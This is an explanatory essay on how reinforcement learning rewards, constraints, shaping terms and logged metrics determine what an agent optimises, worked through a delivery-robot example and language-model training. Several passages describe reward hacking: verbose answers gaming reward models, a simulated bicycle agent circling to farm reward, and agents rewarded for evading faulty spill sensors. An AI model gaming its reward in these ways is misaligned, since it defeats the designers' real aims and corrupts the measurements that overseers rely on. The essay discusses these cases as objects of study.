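# How reinforcement learning objectives and constraints determine which quantities an agent optimises

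## How a quantity enters an agent's learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, a numerical signal. Designers usually care about several quantities at once. A delivery robot, for example, should be quick but should also keep its cargo from spilling. Some of these quantities go into the signal that trains the agent, while others go into a limit, a safety rule, or a log file that the training code never reads. What the agent learns to optimise depends on where each quantity goes, and researchers disagree about where the important ones belong.

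### States, actions, reward and return

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

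*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates state, action and reward with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Electricity use appears in neither the state nor the reward, so two policies that hold the same temperatures earn the same reward even if one uses twice as much electricity.

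The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game or one delivery. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. Training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over the randomness in the policy and the environment. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as part of the environment, even when it runs inside the same machine as the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

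Consider a delivery robot that chooses one of three routes for each delivery.

| Route | Reward per delivery | Expected spills per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 |

Each episode consists of one choice, so the return is the reward for that delivery. A sensor logs the number of spills, but the reward depends only on speed.

### The policy-gradient update

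A policy has adjustable parameters θ (in a neural network, its weights), and its expected return J(θ) depends on them. Policy-gradient methods estimate which small change of θ would raise J fastest and take a step in that direction. The obstacle is that J also depends on the environment, for which the designer usually has no formula. Lambert and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both derive the standard way round it. The probability of a whole episode τ is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

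$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here s is a state, a an action and π the policy. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the gradient of the expected return into an average of the return times ∇log p, and anyone can estimate an average by running the policy and collecting episodes. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and for the environment's responses do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's own terms survive:

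$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

R(τ) is the return of the episode. After each episode, training changes the log-probability of every action taken in proportion to this return. This is the simplest version, called the REINFORCE algorithm. It credits every action in an episode with the same total return, including actions that did not affect the result.

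Raw returns make a noisy signal. If all rewards are positive, every sampled action gets a push upwards, and the good ones pull ahead only because their pushes are larger. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return to expect from that state. The difference is the advantage, A: how much better than expected the return was. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, because action probabilities always sum to one and any gain for one action is a loss for the rest. It does reduce the noise. In Sutton and Barto's test on a ten-action problem with rewards centred near +4, a learner without a baseline did much worse than one with it. The update for a single action becomes

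$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where α is the step size.

For a choice among a few fixed actions, Sutton and Barto give a version simple enough to calculate by hand. Each action has a preference score, and its probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. After the agent draws an action, that action's score changes by α × A × (1 − its probability), and each other action's score changes by −α × A × (its own probability).

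The robot starts with equal scores, so each route has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 7.67. That expected reward is the baseline, and α is 0.1. The robot draws Fast and earns 10, an advantage of 2.33. The score for Fast rises by 0.1 × 2.33 × 2/3, or 0.156, and the scores for Middle and Slow each fall by 0.078. The probability of Fast rises from 0.333 to 0.387, and the other two each drop to 0.306.

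If the robot spilled something on that delivery, the log would gain an entry, but the new probabilities would be exactly the same as without the spill. The calculation uses only the reward, the baseline (itself an average of rewards), the step size and the current probabilities. The same holds for a neural network. In Lambert's short code example, training minimises the negative batch average of the log-probability of the model's output times the advantage. A number that enters neither the log-probability nor the advantage does not affect the gradient. An engineer could delete the line that logs spills, rerun the training with the same random seed and get the same policy.

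Averaged over the robot's draws, a route's score changes by α × (its probability) × (its reward − the current expected reward). Fast's reward is above the expected reward as long as the robot sometimes takes another route, so its score keeps rising. Middle's score rises a little at first, because its reward of 8 is above the initial expected reward of 7.67, then falls once the expected reward passes 8. The robot ends up taking Fast almost every time. The log averaged 0.23 spills per delivery at the start and now correctly shows 0.5.

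### How the update trains language models

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the model is the policy. Lambert describes the usual simplification, in which an episode is one prompt and one complete answer, the whole answer gets a single reward, and that reward is not discounted. The reward commonly comes from one of two sources.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and its score for a new answer serves as the reward. Most RLHF set-ups also subtract a KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty increases as the agent's policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model before RLHF.

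Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. A short program extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with 77 and returns 1 for a match. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, with a reward of 1 if every test passes.

Either kind of reward still needs a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced, gets one by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. For answer i with reward r_i in a group, the advantage is

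$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every answer's reward equals the average and the group supplies no gradient. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

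Models trained in this way typically write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It sometimes runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). As *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, because the reward exists only for the response as a whole. In the primes example, the program checks only the final number, but training can still change the chain of thought a good deal. The update raises the probability of all the reasoning that preceded a correct 77, sound or unsound, and lowers the probability of reasoning that preceded a wrong answer.

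### Where a quantity can stand

A designer who measures something, spills for instance, has five places to put it.

- A term in the reward. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, with a small negative reward at each step for jerky motion. Jerkiness then counts in every advantage, at an exchange rate against placed objects that the designer sets through the penalty's weight.
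- A cost under a constraint. The designer keeps the quantity apart from the reward and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays at or below a limit. The cost still reaches the update, commonly through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm raises while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers while it complies.
- A rule on actions. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot may search, wait or recharge when its battery is low, but recharging is missing from its list of actions when the battery is high. A shield does similar work from outside the learner, blocking or replacing actions that it judges unsafe. The delivery robot could not learn Fast if a rule removed Fast from the list.
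- Part of the observation. The battery level is an input to the can-collecting robot's policy, so the robot can act differently at different levels. Observing a quantity gives the policy something to condition on, without making any value of it better or worse. A delivery robot that sensed its own spills, and earned nothing for avoiding them, would still learn Fast.
- A log entry only. Here the measurement leaves the update untouched. It can still matter through people: an engineer who reads 0.5 in the log may rewrite the reward, stop the run, or use the figure for validation, that is, to accept or reject the finished model.

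Standard software reflects these divisions loosely. In Gymnasium, a widely used library for building training environments, the basic class *Env* returns the observation and the reward separately after each action, along with two flags for the end of an episode and a dictionary called "info". The documentation describes "info" as a place for diagnostics, including performance metrics, variables hidden from the agent and the individual terms that make up the reward. It also lists learning among the dictionary's uses, so one has to look at the learner's code to tell whether training uses a number in "info". Safety-Gymnasium, a related library for research on safe reinforcement learning, adds cost as a separate item.

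Another convention is to write a logged metric as a reward term with weight zero. This is mathematically equivalent to leaving the metric out of the reward, but if the metric fails and returns "not a number", multiplying it by zero still gives "not a number", which corrupts the total reward. Dropping zero-weight terms before summing prevents this.

Different projects can use the same quantity in different ways. In classic RLHF, the divergence from the reference model is a penalty inside the reward. Standard GRPO instead adds it to the training loss as a separate term, so it still affects the parameter updates but not the advantage. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have removed the penalty. Researchers still monitor the divergence closely during training, because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

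### Proxies and reward hacking

Designers can directly measure little of what they care about, so they build most rewards on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the real aim. Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. Lambert's examples from language models include long, confident answers that score well with the reward model but help the user no more than shorter ones.

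*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor enough when the policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as the policy before training. The delivery robot meets that test if its owner privately values each spill at −10. Fast is then truly worth 5, Middle 6 and Slow 5, so the untrained robot, which picks at random, averages 5.33. Training on speed alone makes the robot choose Fast, which earns slightly less true reward than the robot averaged before training.

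The general worry is Goodhart's law, often worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One response is to evaluate a model with a different measure from the one used to train it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies models whose reward comes from grading against a list of criteria. It trains each policy against one automatic grader and evaluates it with a panel of three other models not used in training.

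### Five views

Researchers hold five views on where such quantities belong and what reward does to an agent. The oldest is that a single reward should include everything that matters, so the robot's designer should subtract something for each spill. Supporters of constraints reply that a limit is easier to specify than a penalty, and would have the designer state how many spills per delivery are acceptable. Others would enforce the limit outside the learner, with a shield that blocks dangerous routes even if the policy selects them. A more recent view, prominent in work on language models, is that developers should keep some measurements out of training so that they remain reliable evidence of what the model is doing. The fifth view is that reward strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, so the trained agent does not necessarily have reward as its goal.

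## The view that one reward should carry everything that matters

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If Sutton is right, the delivery robot's owner needs no separate signal for spills, because the correct reward would already account for them.

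In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton go further and propose that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides and persuade people to help. They argue that one number can also represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, which other researchers treat as separate cases, and that a solution to the general problem also solves these special ones.

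There is a practical case too. One number puts all policies on a single scale, and the standard learning and planning algorithms expect it.

### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

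- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
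- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The fifth turns this utility into a sum of rewards. Writing t·A for history A with step t in front, it gives

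$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Now let B be the empty history, with utility zero, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Then

$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

The value of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Applying this rule at every step gives the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary between steps. The reward is Markov, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on that step. A computer-checked version of the theorem exists in the proof assistant Lean.

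Each axiom also excludes some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must give up goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. An owner who would not accept even a tiny increase in the risk of a spill for any gain in speed violates continuity. For this owner, any chance of a spill makes a lottery between a fast clean delivery and a spill worse than a slow clean delivery, so no such lottery is exactly as good as the slow delivery.

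### Penalties as exchange rates

An owner who satisfies the axioms can state how much reward the agent should lose for each spill. If that amount is w, the three routes are worth 10 − 0.5w, 8 − 0.2w and 5.

| Cost per spill, w | Fast | Middle | Slow | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | Fast |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | Fast |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Middle |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Slow |

Fast and Middle are equally good when 10 − 0.5w = 8 − 0.2w, which gives w = 6.67. Middle and Slow are equally good when 8 − 0.2w = 5, which gives w = 15. Fast is therefore best when w is below 6.67, Middle when it is between 6.67 and 15, and Slow when it is above 15.

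The best behaviour changes in jumps as the weight w increases smoothly. Raising w from 6.6 to 6.7 cuts spills from 0.5 per delivery to 0.2, but doubling it from 7 to 14 does not change the route a fully trained robot takes. A designer who tries a few weights and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the penalty is not working.

Designers sometimes choose a weight to guarantee a particular ranking. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models that search for documents before answering a question. The reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for retrieval progress, where both scores run from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer therefore always gets a higher reward than one that scores 0, even if the search behind the second answer was perfect. When answer scores are closer, retrieval progress can reverse the ranking. For example, an answer that scores 0.8 after a perfect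 search gets a reward of 1.05, while a perfect answer with no retrieval progress gets 1. The researchers checked how several weights would reorder 3,840 saved attempts before choosing 0.25.

A reward with many terms is laborious to tune. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, describe the usual reward for walking robots as a weighted main reward, such as forward speed, minus a weighted sum of penalties. Some of these rewards have as many as 16 terms with 11 distinct values to choose, and adjusting one value may take four extra training runs. Bad choices can produce unnatural movement or an unwanted gait. The difficulty of finding the right values doesn't contradict the reward hypothesis, which concerns only whether such values exist.

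### Terms that change only the speed of learning

Some terms in a reward express what the designer wants. Designers add others as hints, because an agent that earns reward only at the end of a long task may rarely reach it by chance. Adding these hints is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides). On each lap it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while retreating.

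Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that cannot cause this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

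$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel. For example, the first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. If it continues forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. The same calculation works from any later state.

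Suppose the bicycle is 5 metres from the goal, the potential is minus the distance in metres, and γ is 0.9. Moving one metre closer earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and moving back again earns 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. With the second step discounted, the round trip earns 1.4 − 0.45 = 0.95. Staying put for two steps also earns 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. If it earned 1 for approaching and 0 for retreating, the round trip would earn 1 and staying put would earn nothing.

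Without the factor γ in the formula, the round trip would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and staying put would earn zero, so the agent would again do better by going back and forth.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to all changes that preserve optimal policies.

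Shaping does change the course of learning. Many agents learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates as one that starts without it and receives the shaping rewards. A potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about which states are good. A bad guess can slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best.

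This gives designers a test for any extra term. Suppose the delivery robot counts its spills, and a designer uses −w times the count as a potential, with no discounting. Each spill immediately lowers the robot's reward by w, but on arrival the potential returns to zero and the robot regains everything it lost, so Fast remains the best route. An ordinary spill penalty is never returned, so it changes what the robot optimises.

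### Goals that no single reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a Markov reward can express every task. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

Their main counterexample needs only two states and two actions. Imagine an agent that passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer wants it to turn in different directions in the two rooms, and does not mind which direction comes first. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. The four policies then earn:

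| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | L₁ + R₂ | Yes |
| Right, then left | R₁ + L₂ | Yes |
| Left, then left | L₁ + L₂ | No |
| Right, then right | R₁ + R₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies the second room's rewards by γ in all four rows and the two sums stay equal.

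A more natural example is a robot on a grid that should keep moving in one direction, whichever it picks. To measure how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a designer can make any set of actions optimal by giving them all the same reward and every other action a lower one.

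*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concedes that a Markov reward can make any one policy optimal, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other. Skalse and Abate still want a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The 1-or-0 reward also requires the designer to know the right policy already, which leaves the agent little to learn.

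Under this stricter standard, Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express an objective over several rewards only if the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out maximising whichever reward is lowest, giving one reward absolute priority over another, and maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, raise the related problem that some reasonable compromises are not optimal at any weight in a weighted sum. Suppose Middle earned 6.5 for speed instead of 8. It would beat Fast only if w were above 11.67 and beat Slow only if w were below 7.5, so the robot would never choose it, even though it would still be faster than Slow and spill less than Fast. However, a robot that takes Fast on 40% of deliveries and Slow on the rest also averages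 0.2 spills, the same as Middle, and averages 7 for speed. An owner who cares about averages should therefore prefer the mixture, and only an owner who needs every delivery to be alike has reason to prefer Middle.

Vamplew and colleagues also note that priorities change. At w = 5, the robot's best route is Fast. If the owner raises w to 10, a robot with separate estimates of speed and spills can switch to Middle immediately, while a robot that has learned only the totals has to learn again. They also make a safety argument, comparing the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses all available resources to make paperclips. They expect that people will not specify every important quantity correctly at first, and argue that separate objectives make mistakes easier to diagnose and correct. This is a good reason to measure and learn the quantities separately,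 but a designer can do so and still have the agent act on their weighted sum.

Most people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce this utility in general, because if two rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, one return must be a scaled and shifted copy of the other. This contradicts the claim in *Reward is enough* that a single reward can represent risk-averse utilities, at least when the reward is Markov and the state contains no record of past rewards.

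### Whether a richer state solves the problem

The usual reply is that these examples give the agent too little information. In the two-room task, the state could include the agent's first turn. The designer could then give a reward of 1 in the second room for turning the opposite way from the first, so both acceptable policies would earn 1 and the unacceptable ones would earn 0.

Bowling and colleagues show how far this goes. If a person's preferences satisfy the first four axioms, a designer can always reward each step by the change in utility that it brings:

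$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here h is the history so far and h·t is that history followed by step t. These rewards telescope, just as the shaping terms did, and their sum is the utility of the whole history. The method also works for the cautious person in the gamble: if the state includes the total earned so far, the reward at each step can be the increase in the utility of that total.

A reward that depends on history requires memory. In the gamble, one extra number is enough, but other goals may depend on the entire history. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible observation sequences after 20 steps, and an agent will almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly for this reason. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

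A richer state can also require knowledge that the designer lacks. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. A designer could mark the states from which return is possible and penalise the others, but would first have to work out which states those are, and the list would change with the environment.

More memory repairs only violations of the fifth axiom. An owner might value a policy by its average payoff minus three times the variance, a measure of how widely payoffs spread around the average. This owner prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0. But a coin flip between 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, less than the sure 0. Mixing each option equally with a sure 0 turns the first into this coin flip and leaves the second unchanged, so the preference reverses,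 which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar variance penalty and propose enlarging the state. This can make the desired policy optimal, but it cannot reproduce the owner's full ranking, because the variance depends on what might have happened as well as on what did.

A limit on average spills creates the same difficulty. Suppose the owner wants the fastest service that averages at most 0.25 spills per delivery. Middle meets this limit and Fast does not, so the owner prefers Middle. But if the robot takes Slow on half of its deliveries, using Middle for the rest averages 0.1 spills and earns 6.5, while using Fast for the rest averages 0.25 spills and earns 7.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the owner now prefers the one with Fast. Whether a spill is acceptable cannot be judged from the record of that delivery alone, because it depends on how often the robot spills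 on the others.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with constraints of this kind can violate both independence and continuity, which puts them outside the reward hypothesis. A supporter of the single reward can reply that the owner has described the aim badly. This reply is fair if each spill costs a fixed amount to clean up, and the owner should then subtract that amount from the robot's reward. The reply is less convincing if an insurer or regulator has set a maximum rate of spills, because the limit is then part of the aim.

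## The view that limits should be stated as constraints

If a regulator allows at most 0.1 spills per delivery, the robot's designer can write that limit directly into the training problem as a constraint. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the basic reference for such problems.

### The constrained problem

A Markov decision process is the formal name for the loop of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the usual definition. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. With one cost and a limit d, the problem is

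$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

A policy that meets the limit is feasible. An infeasible policy is not a candidate, however much reward it earns.

For the delivery robot, a policy is a choice of how often to take each route. Compared with Slow, Middle earns 3 more for 0.2 spills, or 15 per spill. Fast earns 5 more for 0.5 spills, or only 10 per spill. The robot should therefore use its whole allowance of 0.1 spills on Middle, which is enough for half its deliveries, and take Slow on the rest. This policy earns 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. If the robot used the allowance on Fast instead, it could take Fast on one delivery in five and would earn 6.

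### The case for stating a limit

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints. A limit has units, so people who know nothing about training can check whether the robot spills more than 0.1 times per delivery and argue about whether 0.1 is the right number. A weight has meaning only relative to the other terms in the reward. If the designer doubles the reward for speed, a weight of 15 per spill deters spills half as much as before, but a limit of 0.1 still allows the same spill rate.

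Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. A developer who lowers a penalty's weight from 16 to 14 can describe this as routine tuning, even though it raises the fully trained robot's spills from zero to 0.2 per delivery. Raising a limit from 0 to 0.2 has the same effect, but everyone can see that it relaxes the requirement.

Finding the right weight is also hard. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that no simple relation connects a weight to the behaviour it produces. In their example, an agent can cross a river by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and the designer wants it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. To choose a penalty that achieves this, the designer would have to know how much longer the detour takes, which depends on the map. Tessler,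 Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that a weight that produced satisfactory behaviour in one simulated robot could fail badly in another.

Many safety requirements also give no reason to improve further once they are met. Suppose the regulator allows 0.6 spills per delivery. Fast results in 0.5 spills per delivery, which is within the limit, so the owner has no reason to give up any speed. A fixed penalty of 10 per spill would still make the robot take Middle, losing 2 units of reward per delivery to prevent spills that the rules permit.

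This argument depends on the quantity being a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may work better for a soft preference or for a proxy with no clear threshold. For example, an owner who dislikes spills and would always give up something to have fewer has no natural value for d.

### Turning a limit into a moving weight

The standard method combines return and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

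$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,[J_C(\pi)-d],\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the designer chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the return. The designer therefore does best by choosing the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

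Algorithms reverse the order. They find the best policy for a given λ and then adjust λ, which amounts to solving

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;L(\pi,\lambda)$$

This is the dual problem. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward, where r and c are the reward and cost of each step. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a small step downhill changes λ in proportion to the excess cost:

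$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,[J_C(\pi)-d]\big)$$

The step size η determines how quickly the multiplier λ changes. Tessler and colleagues use larger steps for the policy than for the multiplier, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ. A fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero, so λ stays at its starting value.

If the robot has a limit of 0.1, the multiplier λ starts at zero, η = 4, and the robot learns the best route completely between updates, it first takes Fast. Fast exceeds the limit by 0.4, so λ rises by 1.6 per round. After five rounds λ is 8, above the value of 6.67 at which Middle overtakes Fast. Middle exceeds the limit by 0.1, so λ now rises by only 0.4 per round and reaches 15.2 after 18 more rounds. The robot then switches to Slow, which is 0.1 below the limit, and λ falls to 14.8. Middle becomes best again, and λ returns to 15.2.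 From then on the robot alternates between Middle and Slow, averaging 0.1 spills and a reward of 6.5 over each pair of rounds.

### Binding and slack limits

Let π* be the best feasible policy and λ* the solution of the dual problem, and suppose that the two problems have the same optimal value. Then

$$J_R(\pi^*)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda^*)\;\ge\;J_R(\pi^*)-\lambda^*[J_C(\pi^*)-d]\;\ge\;J_R(\pi^*)$$

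The first inequality holds because π* is one of the policies in the maximisation. The second holds because π* meets the limit, so subtracting the term with λ* cannot lower the total. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities must be equalities. It follows that

$$\lambda^*\,[J_C(\pi^*)-d]=0$$

Under this condition, called complementary slackness, either the multiplier is zero or the best policy uses its entire allowance. The robot's best policy changes with the limit as follows.

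| Limit on spills | Best policy | Spills | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Middle 25%, Slow 75% | 0.05 | 5.75 | 15 |
| 0.1 | Middle 50%, Slow 50% | 0.1 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 0.25 | Fast 17%, Middle 83% | 0.25 | 8.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | Fast 100% | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |

At a limit of 0.6 the constraint is slack, because the robot takes Fast from the start and stays 0.1 below the limit. The update would make λ negative, so the algorithm keeps it at zero, and the training reward r − λc is just r. The spill count then has no influence on the policy, but this can change without anyone changing the code. If the company began to carry open containers and Fast spilled 0.8 times per delivery, continued training would raise λ above zero and the robot would start to lose reward for spills.

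At a limit of 0.1, the constraint binds. With the multiplier λ at 15, the robot loses 15 units of reward for every spill the sensor detects, as it would under a fixed penalty of that size. It avoids that loss when the sensor misses a spill, so a binding constraint rewards evading a faulty measurement just as a penalty does. To know whether a constrained cost is shaping the policy, an engineer has to look at the multiplier during training, because a constraint can be in the code without affecting the policy.

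The multiplier is also the rate at which earnings would rise if the limit were relaxed. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 spills per delivery would let the robot earn 6.65 instead of 6.5, a gain of 15 per additional spill. A supporter of the single reward could say that anyone who sets a limit of 0.1 has implicitly set a penalty of 15 per spill and should state it openly. But this figure depends on the available routes. If roadworks ended and Middle earned 9 instead of 8, the limit would keep spills at 0.1 per delivery and the implied penalty would rise to 20. With a fixed penalty of 16, the same change would move the robot from Slow to Middle, and spills would rise from none to 0.2 per delivery.

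### Why reversing the order is safe

Finding the policy first and λ second can give a different value from the reverse order, and the difference is called the duality gap. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example from outside reinforcement learning, in which the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. But if the designer minimises cos x + c sin x for a fixed weight c, the minimum is always at an end of the range. When c is below 1, it is at π/2, where sin x exceeds the limit. When c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is lower than it needs to be. The dual value is 0.5, so the gap is 0.37.

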